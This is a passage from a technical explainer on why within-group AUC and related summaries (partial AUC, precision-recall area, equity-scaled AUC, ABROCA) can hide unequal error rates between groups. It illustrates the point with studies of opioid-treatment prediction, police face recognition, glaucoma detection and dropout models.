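Two groups can have the same AUC and still have different FPRs when each has its own threshold. Suppose civil comments have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both group X and group Y. Abusive comments have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in group X, and a mean of 4.47 and a standard deviation of 3 in group Y. Scores for abuse vary more in group Y because much of it is blatant and scores very high, but some is veiled and scores no higher than civil comments.

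The difference between an abusive and a civil score in group Y has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, so the AUC is Φ(4.47/√10), or 0.921. Group X has the same AUC, but the FPRs needed to reach a given TPR are very different:

| TPR in both groups | FPR in group X | FPR in group Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 12% | 3% |
| 90% | 24% | 27% |
| 95% | 36% | 68% |
| 99% | 63% | 99% |

The curves cross at a TPR of about 89%. Below that, the model works better for group Y, and above it for group X. The two differences cancel in the AUC. (ABROCA, a measure built from the area between two groups' curves, counts both instead of letting them cancel.)

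The size of the gap also depends on which rate is held fixed. With a common threshold of 0.355, the FPR is 36% in both groups, since their civil comments score alike, while the TPR is 95% in group X and 91% in group Y. To raise group Y's TPR to 95%, the site has to lower that group's threshold to −0.465, well within the range of civil comments' scores, which almost doubles its FPR. An auditor would therefore report a gap of less than four points in TPR if the FPR were fixed, but 32 points in FPR if the TPR were fixed.

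One response is to compute the area under only part of the curve. A partial AUC can cover a chosen range of FPRs, and dividing it by the width of the range gives the average TPR there. For FPRs from 0 to 10%, that average is about 59% in group X and 82% in group Y, so the model serves group Y better. A partial AUC can also cover a range of TPRs. For TPRs from 90% to 100%, the average FPR is about 41% in group X and 67% in group Y, so the model serves group X better. Because the choice of range can change which group appears better served, whoever reports a partial AUC should choose the range based on the model's intended use before seeing the results.

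Narrowing the partial AUC's FPR range to a single point gives the TPR at a fixed low FPR. At an FPR of 1%, the model catches 37% of the abuse in group X and 76% in group Y. This measure is easy to explain to a publisher who will tolerate wrongly holding one civil comment in a hundred, but it is noisy. In a test set with 100 civil comments from a group, the highest-scoring one or two determine where the 1% threshold falls. A partial AUC is steadier because it averages over neighbouring thresholds.

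Like the full AUC, both figures depend only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that dividing every risk estimate from a cancer model by 100 would leave its partial AUC unchanged. If each group's curve gets its own thresholds, a partial AUC also fails to detect a shift in one group's scores, just as the full AUC does. Such a shift shows up only in the error rates at the threshold in use.

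### Predicting who will leave opioid treatment

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) found near-equal AUCs but large gaps in error rates in models of addiction treatment. It used US records of 366,825 outpatient treatment episodes that ended between 2015 and 2019, all for adults whose planned treatment included methadone, buprenorphine or naltrexone. The models used information collected at admission to predict whether a patient would drop out early and, separately, whether the patient would stay for more than 180 days. Clinics with few staff could use such predictions to decide whom to call, counsel or follow up.

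Of the four kinds of model that Wang and colleagues trained, gradient-boosted decision trees had the highest AUCs, 0.689 for dropout and 0.684 for staying. These are modest figures. The results for three pairs of groups were:

| Prediction and group | Within-group AUC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early dropout, White patients | 0.690 | 56% | 30% |
| Early dropout, Black patients | 0.673 | 79% | 57% |
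| Staying over 180 days, White patients | 0.680 | 29% | 12% |
| Staying over 180 days, Black patients | 0.694 | 53% | 27% |
| Staying over 180 days, ages 25–54 | 0.680 | 29% | 11% |
| Staying over 180 days, over 55 | 0.661 | 67% | 44% |

The AUCs within each pair differ by less than 0.02. Among patients who did not drop out, the model wrongly flagged 57% of Black patients and 30% of White patients. In all three pairs, the group with the higher FPR also has the higher TPR, which is what a score shift produces at a common threshold. If the model were worse for one group, that group's FPR would tend to rise while its TPR fell.

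Whether the dropout model is unfair to Black patients depends on what happens to the patients it flags. Wang and colleagues point out that a missed case can deprive someone of early help, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary monitoring. The model misses 44% of the White patients who will drop out and 21% of the Black patients who will, so if a flag brings welcome support, the model could also be unfair to White patients.

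The flags are also equally reliable for both races. In the full data, 53% of White patients' episodes and 60% of Black patients' ended in early dropout. Combining these base rates with the TPRs and FPRs gives a precision of about 68% for each group. The COMPAS dispute involved the same pattern of equal precision and unequal false positive rates.

Race was one of the model's inputs, and removing it reduced the FPR gap from 27 to 16 points while lowering the overall AUC by only 0.001. Developers comparing the two versions by AUC would have seen almost no difference. The remaining gap suggests that other inputs carry some of the same information. Among the patients the model wrongly flagged as likely to drop out, Black patients were older than White patients and more often unemployed.

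Wang and colleagues then gave each race its own threshold, chosen on separate validation data. As expected with such similar AUCs, this nearly equalised both rates. The FPR became 37% for White patients and 38% for Black patients, and the TPR was 62% for each. Overall accuracy fell only from 62.6% to 62.4%. White patients now had more false alarms than before, and Black patients who would drop out were less likely to be flagged. With the same base rates, precision works out at 65% for White patients and 71% for Black patients, so it was no longer equal.

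The method worked less well for a neural network, where a 20-point gap in FPR remained. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores were bunched near 0 and 1, so changing the thresholds had little effect on the outcome. In records from 2020 to 2023, the tree model's overall AUC for dropout was higher, at 0.738, and the larger of its two racial gaps (in TPR or in FPR) was 15 points instead of 27. A 15-point gap would still matter to a clinic, and it could not be detected from either AUC.

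### Police face recognition

The problem also appears in face recognition, where accuracy is much higher. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates, for the UK Home Office, the software that searches the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns the custody photographs whose similarity scores exceed a threshold. A search is a positive case if the person is in the database. The TPR is the share of those searches that return the right person, and the FPR is the share of the other searches that return anyone.

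The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, balanced by ethnicity and sex. Lowering the common threshold had these effects:

| Threshold | TPR, Asian | TPR, Black | TPR, White | FPR, Asian | FPR, Black | FPR, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
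| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the TPR is close to 99% in every ethnic group, yet searches for Black people absent from the database produced a false match more than 100 times as often as searches for White people. The FPR was 9.9% among Black women and 0.4% among Black men. If the rates in the table are points on three ROC curves, the area under each is between 0.99 and 1, so a comparison of AUCs would make the system look fair.

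The threshold also determines which disparity appears. At 0.90 there are no false matches in any group, but the software finds 98% of the Asian people it should find and 87% of the Black people. At 0.85 the differences in FPR are not statistically significant in this test. Some of the other estimates are also rough. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and their 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 points.

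A false match harms someone whose photograph is already in the database and who may become a suspect. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic category as the person in the search image, so the number of people affected also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, 37% of the top wrong candidates would be Black women if searches were spread evenly over the six combinations of ethnicity and sex, but 9% if searches followed arrest numbers. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that who is searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is true of the number of false matches, but each search for a Black woman would still carry the same high risk of a false match.

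Police forces had a practical reason to accept more false matches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office has since tested and bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias.

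An earlier test of a different system, the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition, also found that group differences depended on the threshold. The differences were not significant at thresholds of 0.6 or above but appeared at lower ones. MCTD, a technology and democracy research centre at the University of Cambridge, notes that the force had used a threshold of 0.55 in its ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019, before anyone had done this research.

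Some testing programmes routinely report group error rates at a fixed threshold. *FRTE Demographics*, from the US standards institute NIST, sets one threshold for each face recognition algorithm, at which three in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false match overall. It then compares the false match rates of groups defined by age, sex and region of birth. The group rates come from pairs of people who share all three characteristics, which is a harder test than random pairs. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the disparities remained in September 2026.

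### The area under the precision-recall curve

Many researchers who distrust AUC recommend the area under the precision-recall curve instead. This curve plots precision against the TPR, usually called recall in this context, and the area under it is the average precision over all levels of the TPR. For the six comments, precision is 1 with the threshold just below 0.9, 1 just below 0.7 and 3/4 just below 0.4. The area is the average of these, 11/12, or about 0.92.

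The usual argument for the precision-recall area is that positives are often rare. If one comment in 1,000 is abusive, even an FPR of 1% produces about ten false alarms for every abusive comment. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUC for this reason, in a setting where the share of false alarms among detections must be controlled. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) calls the precision-recall area particularly informative when positive cases are rare, and uses it to select classifiers for medical scans.

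However, the precision-recall area is flawed as a way to compare groups, because precision depends on the base rate. When civil comments become ten times as common, as in the earlier example, precision at a threshold just below 0.4 falls from 3/4 to 3/13, and the area falls from 0.92 to 0.74. If the original comments come from one group and the enlarged set from another, every shared threshold gives both groups the same TPR and FPR. The score therefore satisfies equalised odds, yet the areas differ by 0.18. *SubROC* (2025), which searches data for subgroups where a model does unusually well or badly, found the same skew in synthetic data.

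The area under the precision-recall-gain curve is a variant intended to remove this dependence by rescaling both axes by the base rate. *meval* (2025), a toolkit for comparing a model's performance across groups, includes it but warns that it is often undefined for small samples with few positives. Samples from minority groups are typically like this.

McDermott and colleagues identified a more serious problem with using the overall precision-recall area to choose a model. The second half of their Theorem 1 shows that this area also averages FPRs over the positives, but divides each FPR by the share of all cases that score above the threshold. That share is small at high thresholds, so false positives there count for more.

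Theorem 2 concerns the correction of a single mistake, which McDermott and colleagues define as a negative ranked immediately above a positive. Swapping the two puts one more pair in the right order, so it raises the AUC by the same amount wherever it happens. The area under the precision-recall curve rises more when the swap happens at a higher score.

Suppose four comments are ranked in this order from the top: civil, abusive, civil, abusive. The AUC is 0.25 and the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.5. Swapping either the top two comments or the bottom two raises the AUC to 0.5. The precision-recall area rises to 0.75 with the top swap but only to 0.58 with the bottom one.

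Suppose that a model is perfectly calibrated in one group, and that this group's base rate shrinks towards zero while the other group stays the same. By Theorem 3, the probability that the correction that most increases the precision-recall area lies entirely inside the group with the higher base rate then approaches 1. A calibrated model can give few high scores to a group with few positives. With a base rate of 1%, at most 2% of the group can score above 0.5, because at least half of those cases must be positive. The mistakes at the top of the ranking, which affect the area most, therefore tend to be in the other group. A developer guided by the precision-recall area has an incentive to fix those and leave the rest.

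McDermott and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with base rates of 5% in one group and 1% in the other, starting from AUCs of about 0.85. In one version, they corrected 50 mistakes, each time picking one whose correction would most improve the measure being optimised. In another, where changes could also do harm, they tried 15 random reshufflings of nearby cases at each of 25 steps and kept the one that scored best on that measure. When they optimised the overall AUC, both groups' AUCs rose together. Optimising the area under the precision-recall curve favoured the group with the 5% base rate in both versions, and in the reshuffling version the other group's AUC fell.

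The pattern held across 20 random datasets, but the groups were tiny. The reshuffling version had 100 cases in each group, so a base rate of 1% meant about one positive. The AUC of the disadvantaged group therefore depended on the rank of a single case. The experiment illustrates the incentive but gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in practice.

McDermott and colleagues' test on real data gave weaker results. It used four datasets: census incomes, reoffending in the COMPAS data, law students' bar exam results and deaths in intensive care. In each dataset, they made one comparison by sex and one by race. They trained many models with different settings and different weights on the two groups. They then used the gap in within-group AUC to test whether models with a high overall precision-recall area tended to favour the group with the higher base rate. They also tested whether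 this tendency was stronger than in models with a high overall AUC.

Where the base rates were close, as with bar exam passes by sex (96% and 95%), the results were mixed. Where they were further apart, as with income by sex (30.1% and 10.7%), the precision-recall area favoured the group with the higher base rate more than AUC did. Across the eight comparisons, the size of this difference had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the ratio of the base rates. That fits Theorem 3, but there were only eight comparisons, from four datasets, and the largest ratio was under 3, compared with 5 in the synthetic data. The theorem also assumes perfect calibration in the group with the lower base rate, which real models do not achieve, as McDermott and colleagues acknowledge.

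They do think the precision-recall area is useful in some cases. A laboratory that screens molecules and can afford to test only the most promising few has good reason to care most about errors at the top of the ranking, and it has no groups to treat fairly. Rare positives alone do not justify using the measure. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* likewise warns against confusing class imbalance with the costs of errors. The confusion is common. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found 424 that called the precision-recall area better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

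McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC for allocating scarce resources among groups because it weights every correction equally. As in the shifted-group example, however, choosing a model by overall AUC can favour one with a score shift. A developer worried about too many false alarms can measure precision directly for each group at the threshold the system will use.

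## Comparing each group's own AUC and ROC curve

An auditor can compare the within-group AUCs to find out whether a model ranks cases less accurately in one group than in another. When there are many groups, the list of AUCs is hard to take in, so researchers usually condense it into one number.

### Summaries of within-group AUCs

The AUC gap is the highest within-group AUC minus the lowest. Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias*, recommended it to teams building mathematics software for low-income middle schools. It works for any number of groups, including overlapping ones such as girls, Black pupils and Black girls. Lee, Brooks and colleagues took the measure from Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), who predicted which students at four US universities would drop out in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*. The researchers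 in that earlier study found gaps between groups defined by combinations of characteristics that did not appear when they examined one characteristic at a time.

Lee and colleagues state that the goal is accurate prediction for every group and that a model is fair when it performs equally well for all of them. By that standard, a model that ranks everyone at random has a perfect AUC gap of zero, so the gap means little without each group's AUC.

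The worst-group AUC is the lowest within-group AUC. It reflects a view of fairness in which developers maximise performance for the worst-served group, which *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes as a form of robustness. Unlike the AUC gap, the worst-group AUC cannot improve just because another group does worse. If two groups have AUCs of 0.80 and 0.90, adding noise to the second group's scores until its AUC falls to 0.80 closes the gap, but the worst-group AUC remains 0.80.

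Equity-scaled AUC combines overall performance and equality. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness*, proposed it because the usual fairness measures can give a perfect mark to a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone. Their formula is

$$\text{ES-AUC} = \frac{\text{AUC}}{1 + \sum_{g} \left|\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_g\right|}$$

where AUC is the overall AUC and AUC_g is the within-group AUC of group g. With N groups, the result lies between the overall AUC divided by 1 + N and the overall AUC itself.

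Luo and colleagues used it on models that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from retinal scans of 3,300 patients, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White patients. The table compares a standard network with two alternatives. The first adds the researchers' own method, fair identity normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features separately for each group. The second combines that method with an existing fairness technique called FSCL+. The last column is the equalised-odds difference, the largest gap between groups in either TPR or FPR. All figures are averages of five training runs.

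| Model | Overall AUC | Asian | Black | White | AUC gap | Equity-scaled AUC | Equalised-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.850 | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.863 | 0.085 | 0.774 | 13.9 points |
| With normalisation | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.863 | 0.059 | 0.810 | 15.2 points |
| With normalisation and FSCL+ | 0.864 | 0.884 | 0.812 | 0.890 | 0.078 | 0.787 | 6.3 points |

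For the standard network, the three differences from the overall AUC are 0.030, 0.055 and 0.013, which add up to 0.098, so the equity-scaled AUC is 0.850/1.098 = 0.774. The model with normalisation alone is the best of the three by AUC gap, worst-group AUC and equity-scaled AUC, but it also has the most unequal error rates. Its equalised-odds difference is more than twice that of the model with FSCL+.

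Equity-scaled AUC can rise when a model gets worse for one group and better for none. In the example of two groups with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.90, suppose that the overall AUC is 0.85. The equity-scaled AUC is then 0.85/1.10, or 0.77. If noise reduces the second group's AUC and the overall AUC to 0.80, the equity-scaled AUC rises to 0.80. Luo and colleagues say that a fairness technique should at least not reduce performance overall or in any group, but a technique that reduces both can still raise the equity-scaled AUC.

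The formula also compares each group's AUC with the overall AUC, which depends on the mix of groups. For the three mixes in the shifted-group example, the equity-scaled AUC is 0.90, 0.90 and 0.75, compared with 0.92 without the score shift. The shift therefore lowers the equity-scaled AUC, though it leaves the AUC gap unchanged, and the size of the drop depends on the mix. In a mix where the overall AUC equals the within-group AUCs, the shift would not change the equity-scaled AUC.

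Papers also use the name "equity-scaled AUC" for different formulas. *FairEnc* (2026), another glaucoma study, keeps the original sum of the differences. *Fair Distillation* (2024) uses their average, so that adding groups does not automatically lower the result, and *FairMedFM* (2024) uses the standard deviation of the within-group AUCs. For the standard glaucoma network, these two variants give values between 0.81 and 0.83 instead of 0.77. Changing the formula raises the value more than normalisation does, so equity-scaled AUCs from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

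### A readmission model and a limit of 0.05

Some developers set a limit on the AUC gap and treat any model below it as fair. Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, used records of 415,231 admissions to a Boston hospital to predict which patients would have to return within 30 days of discharge. The model that Adisa audited had an overall AUC of 0.689 on 62,285 test admissions. The audit covered 16 groups:

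| Characteristic | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC | AUC gap | Gap in false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | 0.683 (Asian) | 0.694 (Black) | 0.011 | 3.4 points |
| Age | 0.685 (18–50) | 0.697 (85 and over) | 0.012 | 1.6 points |
| Gender | 0.689 (female) | 0.690 (male) | 0.001 | 0.6 points |
| Insurance | 0.678 (Medicaid) | 0.708 (other) | 0.030 | 3.2 points |

Adisa planned to correct the model if an AUC gap exceeded 0.05 or a gap in false negative rate exceeded 10 percentage points. No gap exceeded these limits, so Adisa did not correct the model, and the study reports equitable performance in all 16 groups.

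The study gives no reason for choosing 0.05. An AUC of 0.689 is only 0.189 better than guessing, so a model could lose about a quarter of that advantage in one group and still meet the rule. For a model with an AUC of 0.95, the same limit would allow a loss of only about a ninth.

The estimate of the insurance gap is also imprecise. The group with other insurance had 1,737 admissions. If 18% of them led to readmission, as in the whole data set, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.019 for the difference in AUC between this group and Medicaid patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.07, so the data are consistent both with no gap and with one above the limit. The smaller gap of 0.017 between Medicaid and Medicare patients is better supported. Both groups are large, and the gap is about twice its standard error.

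Adisa also compared missed cases and precision across groups, which many audits based on AUC omit, but did not compare false positive rates. The overall figures imply that the model flagged about a third of the patients who did not return, but the published group results do not show whether that share was the same for Medicaid patients as for everyone else.

### Equal AUCs with unequal error rates

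Within-group AUCs show when a model separates positives from negatives poorly in one group, as the standard glaucoma network did for Black patients. Shifting all of a group's scores equally does not change its AUC, so the AUC gap is zero in the shifted-group example even though that group has a much higher FPR.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in chest X-rays in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a network to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Its AUC was 0.86 for Black patients and 0.85 for White patients. At the threshold they used, the TPR was 60% for Black patients and 43% for White patients, and the FPR was 11% for Black patients and 6% for White patients. Both rates were higher for Black patients, as they would be under a score shift.

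A model's AUC gap between groups can be much smaller than its equalised-odds difference. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an auditing procedure on synthetic patient data with disparities they had built in. For one of their diabetes models, the AUC gap between insurance groups was 0.10, but the equalised-odds difference was 55 points. They rescaled the scores within each group and gave each group its own threshold, in three runs for each of 16 diseases. This reduced the equalised-odds difference in all 48 runs, by 28.5 points on average. Neither step changes the order of scores within a group, so an auditor who looked only at within-group AUCs would have seen no improvement.

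### ABROCA, the area between two ROC curves

An AUC gap also misses the difference between groups X and Y in the earlier example, whose ROC curves cross but have equal areas under them. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed a measure that detects this, the absolute between-ROC area, or ABROCA:

$$\text{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 \left|\text{ROC}_1(x) - \text{ROC}_2(x)\right| dx$$

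Here ROC₁(x) and ROC₂(x) are the two groups' TPRs at an FPR of x. Taking the absolute value after integrating instead of before would give the AUC gap. When the curves cross, one group has the higher TPR at some FPRs and the other group has it at others. ABROCA adds the areas between the curves over these two ranges, whereas the AUC gap subtracts one from the other. ABROCA is therefore at least as large as the AUC gap, and the two are equal when the curves do not cross.

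For groups X and Y, the AUC gap is zero, but ABROCA, the area between their ROC curves, is about 0.053. This area equals the average distance between the curves, whether measured vertically or horizontally. The groups' TPRs therefore differ by about 5.3 points on average at a given FPR, and their FPRs differ by the same average amount at a given TPR. The difference can be much larger at a particular TPR, such as 95%, where the FPRs differ by 32 points.

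ABROCA does not show which group does worse, or where on the curve. Gardner and colleagues suggest plotting the two groups' curves alongside the ABROCA value. They also point out that an auditor who knows which part of the curve matters can integrate over that part alone.

ABROCA is also zero when the groups' scores differ only by a shift, because a shift doesn't change a group's ROC curve. It compares the groups at the same FPR, which they often reach at different thresholds. Gardner and colleagues' description of ABROCA as measuring differences across all possible thresholds is therefore true only in a limited sense.

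The same caution applies where two curves cross. For one business course, Gardner and colleagues mark four crossings and say that choosing the corresponding thresholds would achieve equalised odds. At a crossing, both groups can have the same TPR and FPR, but each group may need a different threshold to reach those rates.

### Five dropout models on 44 online courses

Gardner and colleagues developed ABROCA for education, where a prediction that a student will drop out is neither good nor bad in itself and may serve several purposes. A university might send an encouraging email to many students and offer personal tutoring to a few, using a different threshold for each.

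They tested the measure on five models from earlier research that predict who will drop out of free online courses. The data came from 44 courses, with about 3.1 million students in the training data and 1.1 million in the test data. Each model was trained on earlier sessions of a course, then used students' activity in the first three weeks of the latest session to predict who would continue to the final week. The researchers then compared the ROC curves for men and women. They used software to infer gender from first names and left out students with ambiguous names.

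| Model | Mean ABROCA | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Long short-term memory network | 0.035 | 0.653 |
| Logistic regression | 0.035 | 0.669 |
| Support vector machine | 0.031 | 0.693 |
| Classification tree | 0.028 | 0.715 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.018 | 0.558 |

The classification tree had the highest AUC, and its mean ABROCA was about a fifth lower than logistic regression's. Across all combinations of course and model, the correlation between AUC and ABROCA was 0.029, which is not significantly different from zero. Gardner and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a strict trade-off between performance and fairness. However, a correlation across courses cannot show how one model's ABROCA would change if its developers modified it to raise its AUC.

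Naive Bayes had the lowest ABROCA mainly because it was hardly better than guessing. A model this weak has an ROC curve close to the diagonal in every group, so the groups' curves are also close to each other. A developer who chose the model with the lowest ABROCA would have picked the least useful one for both men and women.

The choice of input data also seemed to matter. The tree and naive Bayes used many more features, including assignment results and forum posts, than the other three models and had lower ABROCA values. With only two models using the larger set and three not using it, the study cannot separate the effect of the features from that of the algorithms.

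ABROCA was also higher in courses where men were a large majority or fewer than about 45% of students. Gardner and colleagues suggest that models trained on unbalanced data perform less evenly across genders. Chance could also produce part of this pattern, because an unbalanced course has few test cases from one gender, and an ROC curve drawn from few cases is irregular.

### How much of a gap is chance

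Even if a model works equally well for every group, the within-group AUCs in a test set will differ somewhat, and the AUC gap is the difference between the highest and lowest. If all groups have the same true AUC and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the expected AUC gap is about 0.03 with two groups, 0.07 with five and 0.09 with ten. Auditing more groups therefore tends to produce a larger gap and a lower worst-group AUC, even if nothing is wrong with the model.

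ABROCA has this problem even with just two groups. Random irregularities make the two estimated curves cross and separate, and the areas between them add up instead of cancelling because the formula takes absolute values. Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, measured the effect by simulation. They drew scores for two equal-sized groups with identical true ROC curves and an AUC of 0.8, trained a simple model, and calculated ABROCA on the test cases. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

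| Test cases in total | Median ABROCA when the true value is zero |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 100 test cases, 95% of the simulated values were above roughly 0.03, so an interval around them would exclude the true value of zero. The real difference between groups X and Y, 0.053, is smaller than the difference chance typically produces at that sample size. The distribution is also skewed, with some values much higher than the median. Borchers and Baker found that small samples and imbalances in the groups or outcomes increase the skew.

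The medians fall roughly with the square root of the sample size. The online courses had about 25,000 test students each on average, and at that size chance would produce an ABROCA of about 0.005 in balanced data, well below the observed means of 0.018 to 0.035. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the typical course's ABROCA, but it could plausibly explain high values in small or unbalanced courses.

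In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) found that no standard distribution fitted the simulated ABROCA values well, and proposed a randomisation test to judge whether a particular ABROCA is larger than chance would produce. The test shuffles the group labels among the test cases many times and recalculates ABROCA after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffled values that exceed the observed one. If it is below 5%, the auditor concludes that the groups' curves really differ.

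Borchers then measured the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With 1,000 test cases, split evenly between two groups and two outcomes, the test reached 80% only when the true AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. For a difference of 0.05, power was well below 80% even with 2,000 cases. If one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, 2,000 cases were too few even for a difference of 0.1. Adisa's limit of 0.05 would be of little use with a test set of that size, because a model could easily exceed it undetected.

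Both sets of simulations create differences between groups by giving them different AUCs, with curves that do not cross. The true ABROCA then equals the AUC gap, so auditors could test the difference between the two AUCs instead. The results do not show how many cases the ABROCA test needs to detect curves that cross but have equal areas, which is the situation ABROCA was designed for.

Small groups also make it hard for audits to detect differences in error rates. Roy and colleagues calculated that detecting an equalised-odds difference of 5 points with 80% power takes about 8,000 patients per group. Their table gives 73% power at 8,000 patients and 88% at 12,000, so the number needed is slightly higher. They had generated 12,000 patients for each disease, but after they divided the test patients by race, income, insurance and other characteristics, the median group had 308 patients. The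 smallest group, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

The number of positives in the smallest group matters most for detecting a gap, because the TPR depends only on positives. When Roy and colleagues compared racial groups, the smallest had about nine positives on average. They calculated that with so few, a gap would have to be about 60 points to be reliably detectable. The observed gap was 27 points, larger than for most characteristics, but it was statistically significant in only 11 of the 16 diseases. The gap between two groups defined by access to food was smaller, at 18.5 points, but significant in all 16, because even the smaller group had 123 positives. Such detection limits are only approximate, since some characteristics had gaps below their own limits that were still significant in every disease.

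Differences between age groups averaged 11 points but were not significant for any disease. The detection limit for age was 33 points. Roy and colleagues conclude that such an audit cannot show whether a disparity is absent or merely undetected. They recommend reporting the number of positives in the smallest group and the smallest detectable gap beside every result. For AUC, auditors should also report the number of negatives, since the estimate depends on both positives and negatives.

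### Groups that nobody named in advance

These comparisons require someone to choose the groups, and a model may fail on a group that nobody thought of or recorded. Bissoto's team searched for such groups in the chest X-rays. A clustering algorithm sorted the 22,281 test images by the network's predictions and by features from a separate, non-medical image model. It produced 15 groups of 223 to 4,354 images. The researchers then checked each group against the available records on patients, equipment and diagnoses to find what its members had in common.

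AUC varied more among the discovered groups, from 0.67 to 0.89, than among 17 groups defined by recorded characteristics such as sex, age, race and type of image. The paper's text reports a range of 0.82 to 0.88 for those 17, although its table includes a group at 0.91. The TPR varied even more, from 10% to 98% in the discovered groups and from 39% to 60% in the other 17.

The characteristics that best explained the discovered groups were mostly technical, such as whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the side and whether tubes or other devices were visible. Sex and ethnicity played a smaller role, so an audit by race and sex alone would not have found these groups. Pacemakers were a defining feature of one group with low accuracy, although only 200 test images had labels for them.

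However, the lowest AUC, 0.67, partly reflects how the algorithm formed the group. Bissoto and colleagues found that this was the only discovered group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other images, and its defining feature was that the network gave its members high scores. At the threshold used, the network flagged 98% of the group's positives and 98% of its negatives. When an algorithm groups cases with similar scores, the scores differ too little to rank the cases well, so the group's AUC tends to be low even if the model works well.

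The search also found differences that the available records could not explain, such as a 24-point gap in TPR between two groups with similar recorded characteristics. Bissoto and colleagues see such results as a reason for doctors to examine the images, which seems a better use of the method than judging fairness.

### Do unequal AUCs show that a model is unfair?

One might argue that a model is unfair if the AUC gap between groups is large and unlikely to be due to chance. This follows if a fair model must serve every group equally well and a group's AUC measures how well the model serves it.

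AUC probably does not measure how well a model serves a group. In the study of opioid treatment, the model that predicted long stays had a slightly higher AUC for Black patients than for White patients, but its FPR for Black patients was more than twice its FPR for White patients. If false positives lead to unwelcome monitoring, Black patients are worse off despite their higher AUC.

The argument also assumes that a model could serve every group equally well, which the available information may not allow. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups, V and W, will develop a disease. In V, half of the people have a true risk of 0.1 and half have 0.9. In W, half have a true risk of 0.4 and half have 0.6. The best possible score is the true risk, which is calibrated within both groups.

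In group V, 90% of the positives have the high score and 90% of the negatives have the low score. A random positive outscores a random negative with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two tie with probability 0.18. Counting ties as one half gives an AUC of 0.90. In group W, the same calculation gives 0.36 for a correct order and 0.48 for a tie, so the AUC is 0.60. The AUC gap is 0.30, and ABROCA is also 0.30 because the curves do not cross. No model that uses the same information can rank group W's cases better.

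The only way to close this gap is to make the score worse for group V. Swapping the high and low scores of a random 37.5% of its members would reduce its AUC to 0.60. Every equality-based summary would then be perfect, but many more people in group V would get the wrong prediction, with no benefit to group W.

An unavoidable gap can still do harm. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags 10% of negatives in group V and 40% in group W. A hospital might reasonably use the score for group V and another test for group W. The within-group AUCs would then be useful, even though they do not show that the developers did anything wrong.

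Pfohl and colleagues examine this problem more generally. They consider an ideal model that gives each person's true probability of the outcome, given the available information, and use causal diagrams to describe four basic ways in which groups can differ:

| Type of difference | What differs between groups | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each set of features is | The risk for people with the same features |
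| Outcome shift | The risk for people with the same features | How common each set of features is |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | The features of people with the same outcome |
| Presentation shift | The features of people with the same outcome | How common the outcome is |

Ideal prediction does not guarantee equal performance on every measure in any of these cases. Groups V and W are an example of covariate shift if the features reveal each person's risk.

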